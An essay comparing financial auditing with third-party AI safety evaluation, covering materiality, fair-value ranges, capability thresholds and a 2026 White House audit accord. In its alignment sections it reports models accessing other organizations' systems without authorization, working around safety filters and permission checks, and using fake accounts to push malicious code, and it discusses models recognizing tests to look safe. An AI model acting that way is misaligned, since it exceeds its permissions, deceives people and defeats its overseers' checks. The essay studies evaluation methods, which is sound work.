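# How third-party AI safety evaluators can handle judgment, with lessons from financial auditing

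## Audits, estimates and outside evaluation of AI models

In third-party AI safety evaluation, people outside the company that built an AI model test it and check the company's claims about it. They assess, for example, whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Tests only partly answer such questions. Evaluators must also use judgment, so two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions from the same results.

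Financial auditors have long had to give opinions on accounts containing figures that nobody can look up, such as the value of a business that has never been for sale. The accounts also usually rest on the assumption that the company will still be in business in a year. In September 2026, six large AI companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors too.

### What a financial audit is

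Each year the managers of a public company publish financial statements showing what the company owns, owes, earns and spends. Managers have reasons to make the figures look good, and investors cannot check them from outside. So the company has to hire an independent accounting firm to examine the statements and report on them publicly.

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the general standard for audits of US public companies, management is responsible for the company's financial statements, and the auditor is responsible for expressing an opinion on them. The auditor gathers evidence, for instance by confirming balances with banks, counting inventory and reading contracts, until there is enough good evidence to judge whether the statements give a fair picture under the applicable accounting rules. The auditor must be independent of the company, both in fact and in the eyes of a reasonable investor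 who knows the circumstances, and must assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest.

A favorable opinion gives reasonable assurance, which the PCAOB describes as a high but not absolute level of assurance, without putting a percentage on it. Auditors reach it by reducing audit risk, the chance that they give the wrong opinion on accounts that contain a serious error. Many US companies also need an audit of their internal controls, the approvals and cross-checks that keep errors out of the accounts. For these companies, the auditor looks for material weaknesses in the controls as well as errors in the figures.

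Under the US Supreme Court's test, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* builds on that test and requires auditors to use their judgment to set a specific dollar threshold before they plan their work. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year before tax and its auditor sets the threshold at $5 million. An $8 million overstatement of sales would be material, but a $40,000 mistake in the travel budget normally would not. Because small errors can add up, the auditor uses a lower figure, called the tolerable misstatement, when examining each account. Some items also need a lower threshold because of their nature. For example, investors may care about quite a small error in a deal between the company and one of its own directors.

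An outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), sets the standards for audits of US public companies, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB (2025) describes itself as a nonprofit corporation that oversees public company audits to protect investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, appoints the board's members and must approve its standards and budget, according to Thomson Reuters.

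The board is still operating, but on a smaller budget. The SEC approved a 2026 budget 9.4% below the previous year's, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*. In November 2026 the board adopted a 2027 budget of $350 million, down from $362.1 million, and a strategic plan that runs to 2030. The SEC has not yet approved the 2027 budget, according to *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026).

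The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets international auditing standards, which many countries adopt and their own regulators enforce. The United Kingdom's regulator is the Financial Reporting Council (FRC). The British government has scrapped a bill that would have turned the FRC into a larger body with a new name, according to ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales. Ministers still intend to put the FRC on a "statutory footing," but ICAEW, which itself regulates audit firms, is not sure what that will mean.

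### Estimates and forecasts in the accounts

An auditor can check a bank balance with the bank, but fair value is harder to check. It is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale between market participants on the date of the accounts, and for many assets no such sale has taken place. ICAEW's *IFRS 13 Fair Value Measurement*, a guide to the international accounting standard, sets out three levels of fair value, based on the inputs used to estimate it.

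Level 1 covers assets with a quoted market price. A hundred shares in a large listed company are worth a hundred times the quoted share price. Level 2 covers assets that have no such price of their own but can be valued from other market evidence. A common example is a bond that trades only a few times a year, which its owner can value from the quoted prices of similar bonds. Level 3 covers assets for which important inputs to the valuation can't be observed in any market. A fund that owns a tenth of an unlisted start-up has no quoted price and perhaps no similar company to compare, so its managers must estimate inputs such as future sales growth from the best information they have. The auditor then has to decide whether the evidence supports a number produced by people with an interest in it.

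The going-concern judgment is about the company as a whole. Companies ordinarily prepare their accounts on the assumption that they will keep paying their debts when due, without a forced sale of assets or a rescue deal with lenders. The PCAOB's *AS 2415* requires the auditor to evaluate whether there is "substantial doubt" about this for a period of up to one year after the date of the financial statements. The auditor starts with warning signs in the evidence already gathered, such as repeated losses, a loan in default or the departure of a main customer. If together they raise substantial doubt, the auditor looks at management's plans, such as a new loan or the sale of a division, and judges how likely they are to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph to the published report to say so.

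The PCAOB cautions that auditors are not responsible for predicting the future, and that a company's collapse soon after a report without a warning does not by itself show that the audit was poor. It also says readers should not treat the absence of a warning as assurance that the company will survive, though many probably do. The IAASB (2025) has strengthened its own going-concern standard in response to corporate failures that raised questions about auditors' work. The new version applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026.

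### Evaluating AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, base their safety policies on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which the company must apply stronger safeguards or take on other duties. One common threshold is the ability to give substantial help to someone developing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes the usual process. The developer tests whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A threshold works somewhat like materiality in an audit, since it marks the point at which a finding starts to matter. But no one can express it in dollars,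 and people can disagree about what counts as substantial help.

Testers use dangerous-capability evaluations for the first step. They may question a model about the laboratory procedures that experts consider the bottleneck in making a biological weapon. For hacking, they often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Results depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing power or extra training to get a model to show its full ability. When testers do this poorly, the model looks safer than it is.

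A score also needs interpretation. A model that does well on a quiz about pathogens might be able to help build a weapon, or it might just know a lot of microbiology. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as an example of a question an outside reviewer should look into. Another is whether capture-the-flag exercises measure the ability to carry out real cyberattacks or only skill at solving puzzles.

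An alignment assessment examines what a model tends to do, given the chance. Investigators look for aims the developer did not intend and try to estimate how harmful those aims could be. They may stage a situation in which the model would gain by deceiving its overseers, read the reasoning it writes as it works, or search records of its behavior in ordinary use. Good behavior in these tests is hard to interpret, partly because a capable model may recognize that a situation is staged.

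Developers bring such findings together in risk reports, where they argue, with evidence, how large the risk from their models is. A risk report is the closest thing in AI to financial statements, because the company makes the claim and is responsible for it, and an outsider can then examine it.

The Frontier Model Forum describes several kinds of work that outside assessors do. They may confirm the developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods, or checking whether its results support a conclusion such as "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development." They may test the same claim with their own methods, including attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Or they may provide expertise the developer lacks. Confirmation most resembles a financial audit. Assessors who run their own tests produce new evidence about the model, and those who provide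 expertise are closer to the developer's staff than to its auditor.

The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and the report reflects their position. It presents outside evaluation as a complement to internal testing, to be used "where appropriate," with developers choosing when it happens and how deep it goes. Developers also largely decide what access evaluators get.

Only a small number of organizations do this work:

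- METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own. It also reviews developers' risk reports.
- Apollo Research, founded in London, specializes in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend.
- The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and probes their safeguards.
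- SecureBio, a nonprofit, concentrates on biological risks and has helped build tests of practical laboratory knowledge in virology.
- Accenture, the global consulting company, is much the largest business among them, and AI evaluation is a tiny part of what it does.

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum called this field "relatively nascent." It found few organizations able to do rigorous and secure assessments. It also found no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Researchers have proposed graded levels of assurance for AI audits, but nothing yet is as widely accepted as reasonable assurance is in accounting.

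### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models accessed systems they were not supposed to during testing. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its Claude models accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

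The two-page accord sets out four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board of directors should oversee all of these people and receive their reports.

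This arrangement is much like the one for financial reporting at public companies, which has controls, internal audit, external audit and an audit committee. The external auditor's task under the accord is closest to the audit of internal controls, since it concerns whether the company's checks work. It does not settle whether the model itself is dangerous, because a company's controls could all work as designed while its model poses a risk that nobody designed a control for. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) similarly concludes that audits of the model give the most direct insight into dangerous capabilities, while audits of the surrounding system and of the company's governance give broader and more durable coverage, as risk comes to depend more on the organization's controls than on the failure of a single model.

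The accord set no dates. They were set on December 3, 2026, after the companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force. Under the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company has until December 31, 2026, to set up an internal team and engage an outside auditor to "monitor model safety." The companies must also announce by that day how and when they will put technical safety controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then. Monitoring model safety sounds broader than checking controls, so the auditors will need to know which they have agreed to do.

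It is also unclear what standards they will audit against. The outside-assessment requirements are broad, as Duball describes them in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and the signatories agreed to keep meeting to establish standards, which suggests that detailed audit criteria did not exist when they signed. The deadlines add to the problem, because a company can meet them by hiring its auditor a month before it has even minimum standards of its own. A financial auditor, by contrast, starts with accounting rules that the client did not write.

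The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, and companies face no penalty for failing to comply. The pledges are voluntary. Duball reports that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding." Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start.

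Even if governments and companies filled those gaps, auditors would still face the harder problem of what to do when the evidence runs out and the question is still open. Under PCAOB standards, a financial auditor who cannot obtain enough evidence to form an opinion must either disclaim, which means stating that no opinion is possible, or withdraw from the job. That rule works when a client's records are lost or withheld. It helps less with irreducible judgment, the part of a conclusion on which competent people can still differ after seeing all the evidence they can practically obtain. Valuing an unlisted start-up involves some irreducible judgment, and so does finding that a model's risk of misalignment is low. Financial auditors do not disclaim whenever a conclusion requires such judgment. If they did, many banks and investment funds would never get an opinion.

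## Where judgment enters a valuation and an AI safety finding

How much irreducible judgment a conclusion contains depends on where in the reasoning someone had to make a choice, and on whether evidence could have determined that choice. The choices are easier to follow in a valuation than in an AI safety finding because they end up as numbers in a formula.

### A valuation with no market price

Take an invented example. A fund owns loans to private companies that together promise $1 billion, due in a single payment five years from now. The loans are Level 3 assets, since nobody trades them or anything much like them. The fund's managers estimate their value like this:

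value = face value × (1 − default probability × loss given default) ÷ (1 + discount rate)⁵

The default probability is the chance that a borrower fails to repay. Loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender then loses. The discount rate is the yearly return a buyer would want for waiting five years and bearing the risk.

The managers choose 30%, 60% and 10%. On those figures the fund should expect to lose 18% of the face value and collect $820 million. At 10% a year, $820 million in five years is worth about $509 million today. Other competent people could choose other inputs:

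| Inputs | Default probability | Loss given default | Discount rate | Expected payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 20% | 50% | 8% | $900 million | $613 million |
| Managers' | 30% | 60% | 10% | $820 million | $509 million |
| Pessimistic | 40% | 70% | 12% | $720 million | $409 million |

The highest and lowest values are $204 million apart. If the auditor has set materiality (the size of error that would matter to investors) at $10 million, the gap is about 20 times that. Even raising the discount rate from 10% to 10.5%, with nothing else changed, lowers the value by about $11 million, which also exceeds materiality.

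Each input requires judgment. To estimate the default probability, the managers have to decide which past borrowers resemble theirs and whether to include data from as far back as the last financial crisis. To estimate loss given default, they have to judge what the borrowers' assets would fetch in a forced sale. For the discount rate, they might start from the yield on traded bonds and add a premium because these loans are hard to sell, but they can't get the size of that premium from market prices.

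The formula is also a choice. It treats the default probability and the loss given default as unrelated, although in a recession more borrowers default and their assets sell for less. The expected payment already allows for default losses, so the discount rate should not count them again. It should still include a premium for the risk that losses are worse than expected, and valuers can differ on how large that premium should be.

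The IAASB's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* (2017), a draft of its standard on accounting estimates, separates three things that can make an estimate go wrong: complexity, the need for management to use judgment, and estimation uncertainty. The older standard had concentrated on estimation uncertainty. The distinction is useful because each calls for a different response from the auditor. An auditor can find mistakes in a complicated model by rebuilding it, and may learn by asking managers why they left the crisis years out that they had no good reason. But checking cannot remove estimation uncertainty, because nobody can know today which borrowers will default in year four.

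Evidence can narrow the gap between the top and bottom rows. Suppose new appraisals of the borrowers' property persuade everyone that loss given default is 60%. The optimistic value then falls to $599 million and the pessimistic one rises to $431 million. The gap is still $168 million, or about 17 times materiality. Auditors deal with the remaining gap mainly by testing management's figure against a range.

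### The chemical and biological finding for Claude Mythos 5.1

Most of the choices in a dangerous-capability finding are never expressed as numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, contains enough detail to follow one such finding from beginning to end. Anthropic treats the model as able to give significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, a threshold it calls CB-1. It concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons.

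Such a finding starts from a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. For CB-2, Anthropic asks whether the model could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would normally have to recruit. Evaluators who worried more about a model making an already expert team much faster would look for different evidence. Anthropic's earlier wording was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams," according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, and Anthropic called the new wording a clarification. Evidence that a model saves experts time would seem to count for more under the old wording than the new.

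Nobody can run the real test, which would mean making a weapon, so evaluators use proxy tasks. Anthropic asked specialists to work through weapons scenarios with the model, an exercise known as red teaming. It also ran a planning exercise about protecting a crop from disease, along with automated tests of virology knowledge and biological sequence design. Automated tests are the easiest to repeat and compare. In an earlier survey, the research institute Epoch AI found that automatically graded question sets made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But these tests are only distantly related to the question about the missing specialist. Anthropic plans to retire one of its older automated tests because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the model's designs would work in a laboratory.

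Someone also has to decide which version of the model to test and what resources to give it. For the red teaming, Anthropic used an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, so that refusals would not hide the model's abilities. Anthropic suspects this version was somewhat worse at scientific reasoning than the finished model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence in the result.

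Scoring adds the judgment of more people. Red teamers rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median score was 2 (specific information that saves an expert meaningful time), and nobody gave a 4.

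Automated scoring involves choices too. When Anthropic updated its software for a virology test, Claude Mythos 5's score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 0.59 to 0.55, which reversed their ranking. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which is reasonable for gaps this small, but a rule that relied on the ranking would have produced a different result after the update.

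Anthropic also sets score levels that it considers notable. The level is 0.80 on two long virology tasks, where Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On an RNA sequence design task, the model matched the best of 57 people who had taken it. These results don't show whether the model crosses CB-2, because Anthropic treats the RNA task as an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient," and no score on any of the tests corresponds to replacing a world-leading specialist.

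Anthropic's own evidence is mixed on the last step, from test results to real-world harm. In the crop exercise, five teams each paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agree that generalists with the model largely overcame the expertise gap, which sounds a lot like the model substituting for scarce expertise.

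Anthropic weighed that result against what the red teamers reported. They found that the model rarely came up with ideas they considered new, accepted weak questions without challenging them, and made optimistic plans with errors that only someone who knew the field would catch. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses would stop the model from replacing a top specialist in open-ended weapons research. This is a plausible reading, particularly because the crop exercise had only five teams and a defensive task that a good generalist might manage anyway. Still, another evaluator could give the exercise more weight and be less sure. Anthropic had already described the CB-2 decision on the previous model, Claude Mythos 5, as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

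In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers examined the Mythos 5.1 determination using only the public evidence. They agreed that the model probably does not cross CB-2, but objected that the finding depends too heavily on subjective, time-consuming work by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemical weapons. When one of three raters gives a 0 and the other two liken the model to a knowledgeable specialist, it is hard to say what a typical chemist would find. The reviewers asked Anthropic to recruit more experts and develop new automated tests, since human studies may not keep up with the models.

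They also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power on the RNA task. Anthropic told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The reviewers noted that a million tokens cost about $50, while a scientist with the relevant skills earns roughly $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the human participants had received two to ten times the model's resources. (Their wage figures alone would imply six to fifteen times, but the model also had a specialized processor.) They wanted Anthropic to raise the model's budget, show how the score changes as the budget grows, or explain why the current budget is enough.

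Anthropic also ran a version of the task with two million tokens, in which the model could read reports of earlier attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its performance in the ordinary setting was not its limit. The extra tokens and the reports were introduced together, so their separate effects are unknown. A higher score might not have changed the CB-2 decision, because Anthropic based it on weaknesses that the RNA task does not test.

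The reviewers were most troubled to find no sign that an outside body had checked the conclusion itself. Outside partners had built and graded some of the tests, but according to the published record, everyone who weighed the results against each other worked for Anthropic.

### How far the results move

Researchers have recently measured how much test results depend on such choices. They mostly studied ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding, so the effects may be larger or smaller in weapons research.

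In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from one million to ten million added about 12 percentage points on average. Raising the budget above its usual level produced a similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. But nearly doubling the already large budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 points. So an evaluator can't apply a standard correction for a low token budget and has to measure the effect on each test.

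All ten models the team tested on capture-the-flag hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. A score at a fixed budget is therefore a lower bound on what a model can do. The gap between the score and the model's actual ability may grow, because newer models tended to make better use of large budgets.

These scores also depend on how evaluators count success. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers to each question and gave credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised scores by about 17 points compared with counting only the first answer. Whether this is the right way to count depends on the threat model. A hacker learns quickly whether an attack has worked and can try again, whereas someone with twenty candidate plans for a long experiment may have no way to tell which one is right.

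Another choice is the scaffold, the software that organizes a model's planning and its use of tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on the same everyday research tasks, such as finding facts online and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst scaffold. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures gives a difference of 14 points, so excluding them doubled the result. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold.

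Question wording and grading method matter at least as much in tests of safe behavior. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions on topics such as social bias and flattery. The format changed the models' measured safety by roughly 5 to 20 points. Part of that difference comes from grading, since software extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model judged the open-ended ones. In a separate check, Gringras found that replacing the AI judge with a simple search for refusal words would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

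Averages can hide effects like these. One scaffold in the same study split questions into pieces before giving them to the model. On the flattery test, it made Claude Opus 4.6 look 17 points less safe and Llama 4 look 19 points safer. An evaluator who tested only one of these models and assumed the scaffold affected the other the same way would have gotten the direction of the effect wrong.

### Alignment assessments and models that notice the test

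An alignment assessment involves most of the same choices, but it is harder because the model may recognize a staged test. This matters less when evaluators measure ability, since a model that can't do a task will fail whether or not it recognizes the test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims. One is that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment itself. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely," so somebody has to judge how strongly they support the claim together. Two independent arguments that each cut the odds of a problem by a factor of five would together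 cut them by a factor of 25. But if both would fail for the same reason, such as the models being good at hiding bad aims, the second adds very little.

Investigators also have to interpret the behavior they find. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it reviewed. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no separate goal. A more suspicious reader could accept the same facts and still worry about a model that gets around controls when they are in its way.

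The hardest disagreements are over how to interpret good behavior in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The institute and Anthropic both found it the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training may have improved them, or they may have recognized the evaluation and acted accordingly.

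The model would behave well in the test under either explanation, so running the test a thousand more times would not show which is right. More realistic tests would help somewhat, and so would studying the model's internal workings or checking its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. But Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, so the absence of any mention of a test is weaker evidence than it would be for an older model. In its August report, Anthropic also lists as a limitation that its models may notice tests more often than it believes.

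### What better evidence would settle

The irreducible part of a judgment is what two competent evaluators would still disagree about after seeing all the evidence that someone could obtain before the decision is due, at a cost proportionate to the stakes. Evaluators can test for this by listing that evidence and asking whether it would resolve their disagreement. If it would, they have a gap in the evidence, and someone should fill it.

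A valuation involves irreducible judgment when one valuer puts the probability of default at 20%, another puts it at 40%, and the loan files support both estimates. This differs from uncertainty about the future, which remains even when both valuers agree on 30%.

Much of the disagreement described above fails the test because someone could remove it. Anthropic could run the RNA task at several budgets and publish the curve. It could also ask twenty chemists for scores to see whether the 0 was a fluke. If ten of them gave a 0, though, Anthropic would know that chemists disagree but not which half to believe.

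Wider searches can settle some questions about alignment. Anthropic found three of the four cases of unauthorized access by Claude models when it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. It reports in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the fourth was in records the search should have included but missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. That leaves much less room for argument about how many such incidents there were, but searching more records does little to explain why the models behaved as they did.

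Better access removes another part of the judgment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from Anthropic's internal risk report alone. Reviewers in that position can test the argument, but they have to take the underlying evidence largely on trust. For a later study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR received a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. That study is the closest thing so far to a test of which questions access can settle.

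Access to confidential evidence left some questions open. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of this evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations," and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic held that its models had not crossed the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

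Some judgment remains even with good access, but "irreducible" is a slightly misleading word for it because it suggests a permanent limit. How much judgment remains depends on the evidence and methods available at the time. Researchers may find a reliable way to tell from a model's internal workings whether it has recognized a test, and the dispute over the newer Claude models would then become an ordinary question of fact. In the invented loan example, part of the answer will be known in five years, when the borrowers have either repaid or defaulted. Even then, one batch of loans cannot prove that 30% was the right probability, just as one rainy day cannot prove that a forecaster was right to say 30%.

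Some of the remaining disagreement also comes from wording. Two evaluators might agree on everything Mythos 5.1 can do but disagree about whether it "functionally" replaces a specialist. Anthropic could end that argument by writing a more exact definition, such as a required result in a larger version of the crop exercise. People would then argue about whether the exercise represents the danger they care about. That would still be an improvement, because they could have the argument once, before anyone has seen a result they would like to explain away.

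Calling judgment "irreducible" is most misleading when a developer has done too little testing. A developer that has asked three chemists and tried one computing budget can't fairly call the remaining judgment irreducible, because it doesn't yet know how much would remain after more testing. By that standard, much of the judgment in the Mythos 5.1 finding is still reducible. It is more reasonable to call METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the acceleration threshold irreducible, since it persisted despite extensive access, although a clearer threshold might have narrowed it.

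Auditing standards already allow for a remainder of this kind. They require auditors to judge whether an estimate is "reasonable," not whether it is correct. When the IAASB revised its standard on estimates, it debated whether "reasonable" was clear and demanding enough, and heard the objection that such a subjective term could undermine auditors' skepticism. It considered alternatives but kept the word and added guidance on what it means.

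## Bounding an estimate with a range

Nobody knows exactly what the fund's loans are worth, so the auditor tests whether the evidence supports the managers' figure. Usually the auditor works out a range of reasonable values and checks whether the managers' figure falls within it. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic also produced ranges, but there the question was whether the true figure was above or below a fixed threshold.

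### Three ways to test an estimate

The PCAOB's *AS 2501*, the US standard on auditing estimates, allows three approaches, alone or in combination. The auditor can test the process that produced the company's figure, develop an independent estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. *ISA 540 (Revised)*, the IAASB's international standard, allows the same three approaches.

To test the process, the auditor examines each part of the managers' calculation. For the $1 billion of private loans in the earlier example, the auditor checks that the formula suits such loans, that the default records are accurate and complete, and that the managers have a reasonable basis for each significant assumption. The discount rate is significant because a small change in it moves the value by more than materiality, and managers who wanted a higher value could set it too low. The auditor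 compares the rate with market information, past experience and the assumptions in the company's other estimates. If the managers discount these loans at 10% but use 13% for similar loans elsewhere in the accounts, they need to explain the difference.

To make an independent estimate, the auditor uses some or all of his or her own methods, data and assumptions, and needs a reasonable basis for them. An auditor who uses the company's data has to test it first, because rerunning the managers' formula on their default records doesn't check whether those records are right. The estimate can be a single figure or a range. Under guidance from Australia's standard setter, the AUASB, an auditor can also build a range for one input, such as the discount rate, and test the managers' choice against it.

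Later events can be the best evidence. If the accounts are dated December 31 and the fund sells a tenth of the loans in January, the price is a strong indication of what the rest were worth. But an event counts only as far as it reflects conditions on the date of the accounts. If a borrower defaults in February, the default is relevant if the borrower was already running out of cash in December, but not if it defaulted because its only factory burned down in February. Some estimates can never be clearly confirmed or refuted, since, as the AUASB notes, a later sale price may differ simply because buyers have changed their minds.

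Reviewers of AI developers have used similar approaches without a standard requiring them to. METR (2026) examined the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR first tested Anthropic's process, which relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticized the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and a summary that counted one missing answer as a "no." METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone.

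METR agreed in the end because of what had happened since the model's release. Its own tests had shown that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than the tests, since a company that had automated a field might not disclose it. Still, an auditor would recognize this situation, in which later events supported the company's figure even though its process did not.

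### How the width decides the result

An auditor cannot widen a range just to be safe. The PCAOB requires the range to contain "only reasonable outcomes" and to have sufficient appropriate evidence to support it. Under the guidance to *ISA 540 (Revised)*, the auditor normally needs to show only that both ends of the range are reasonable, without separate evidence for each amount in between.

Under *AS 2810*, a companion US standard, there is ordinarily no misstatement if the company's figure lies inside the range, even when the auditor thinks another figure is better supported. If the figure lies outside the range, the misstatement is the distance to the nearest end. The international rule is the same.

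Suppose the fund's managers had booked the loans at $600 million rather than $509 million. They could get there by using the optimistic figures for defaults and losses and a discount rate of about 8.5%. With materiality at $10 million, the result depends on what the auditor compares it with:

| Auditor's independent estimate | Misstatement in the $600 million | Multiple of materiality |
|---|---|---|
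| Range of $409–613 million | None | 0 |
| Range of $450–560 million | $40 million | 4 |
| Single figure of $509 million | $91 million | 9 |

The loans and the booked value are the same in every row. An auditor with the first range would accept the accounts, while an auditor with the second would ask the managers to change them.

The first range runs from the value when every input is at its most pessimistic to the value when every input is at its most optimistic. The second range, about $465 million to $558 million, comes from changing one input at a time and leaving the others at 30%, 60% and 10%. The PCAOB requires auditors to evaluate assumptions in combination as well as individually. An auditor who found support for each optimistic input, but none for all three being right at once, could defend a range close to the second one.

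The managers can answer that defaults, recoveries and the return buyers want tend to move together with the economy, so someone who is optimistic about one input has reason to be optimistic about the others. The auditor could look at how the three moved together in past booms and recessions. That would help, but the auditor would still have to decide how similar those periods were to the present one, so choosing the ends of the range would take some of the judgment the range was meant to contain.

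Auditors also have an incentive to do less work, because ruling out fewer values may leave them with a wider range and fewer arguments with the client. The requirement for evidence is supposed to prevent this, since a value isn't reasonable just because nobody has disproved it. But the requirement depends on someone checking how the auditor chose the ends of the range.

Even the stricter auditor leaves the managers a lot of discretion. They could correct the whole $40 million by lowering the value to $560 million, which is still $51 million above the $509 million figure.

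### Ranges many times wider than materiality

The range for the invented loans is far wider than materiality, and the ranges for real estimates can be too. Brant Christensen, Steven Glover and David Wood (2012) made this case in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, using companies' public filings, some of which disclose how far an estimate would move if an input changed. Fairly small changes in the inputs could move the reported figure by many times the materiality an auditor would likely use.

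This happens mainly because auditors often base materiality on profit, while the estimates concern assets much larger than profit. If a bank earns $2 billion a year before tax and holds $50 billion of hard-to-value assets, materiality at 5% of profit would be $100 million. A 1% error in valuing those assets would be $500 million, five times materiality.

These examples show that auditors sometimes give reasonable assurance on accounts containing a number that nobody could estimate to within materiality. They can't show how common the problem is, because they come only from companies that publish such figures. The sensitivities are also not the same as an auditor's range, since a company that discloses the effect of a one-point rise in its discount rate has not said that the higher rate is reasonable.

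Christensen, Glover and Wood wanted standard setters to change both accounting and auditing rules so that readers could see how imprecise such estimates are and would not assume from the audit report that every number is equally precise. They did not think more audit work would solve the problem.

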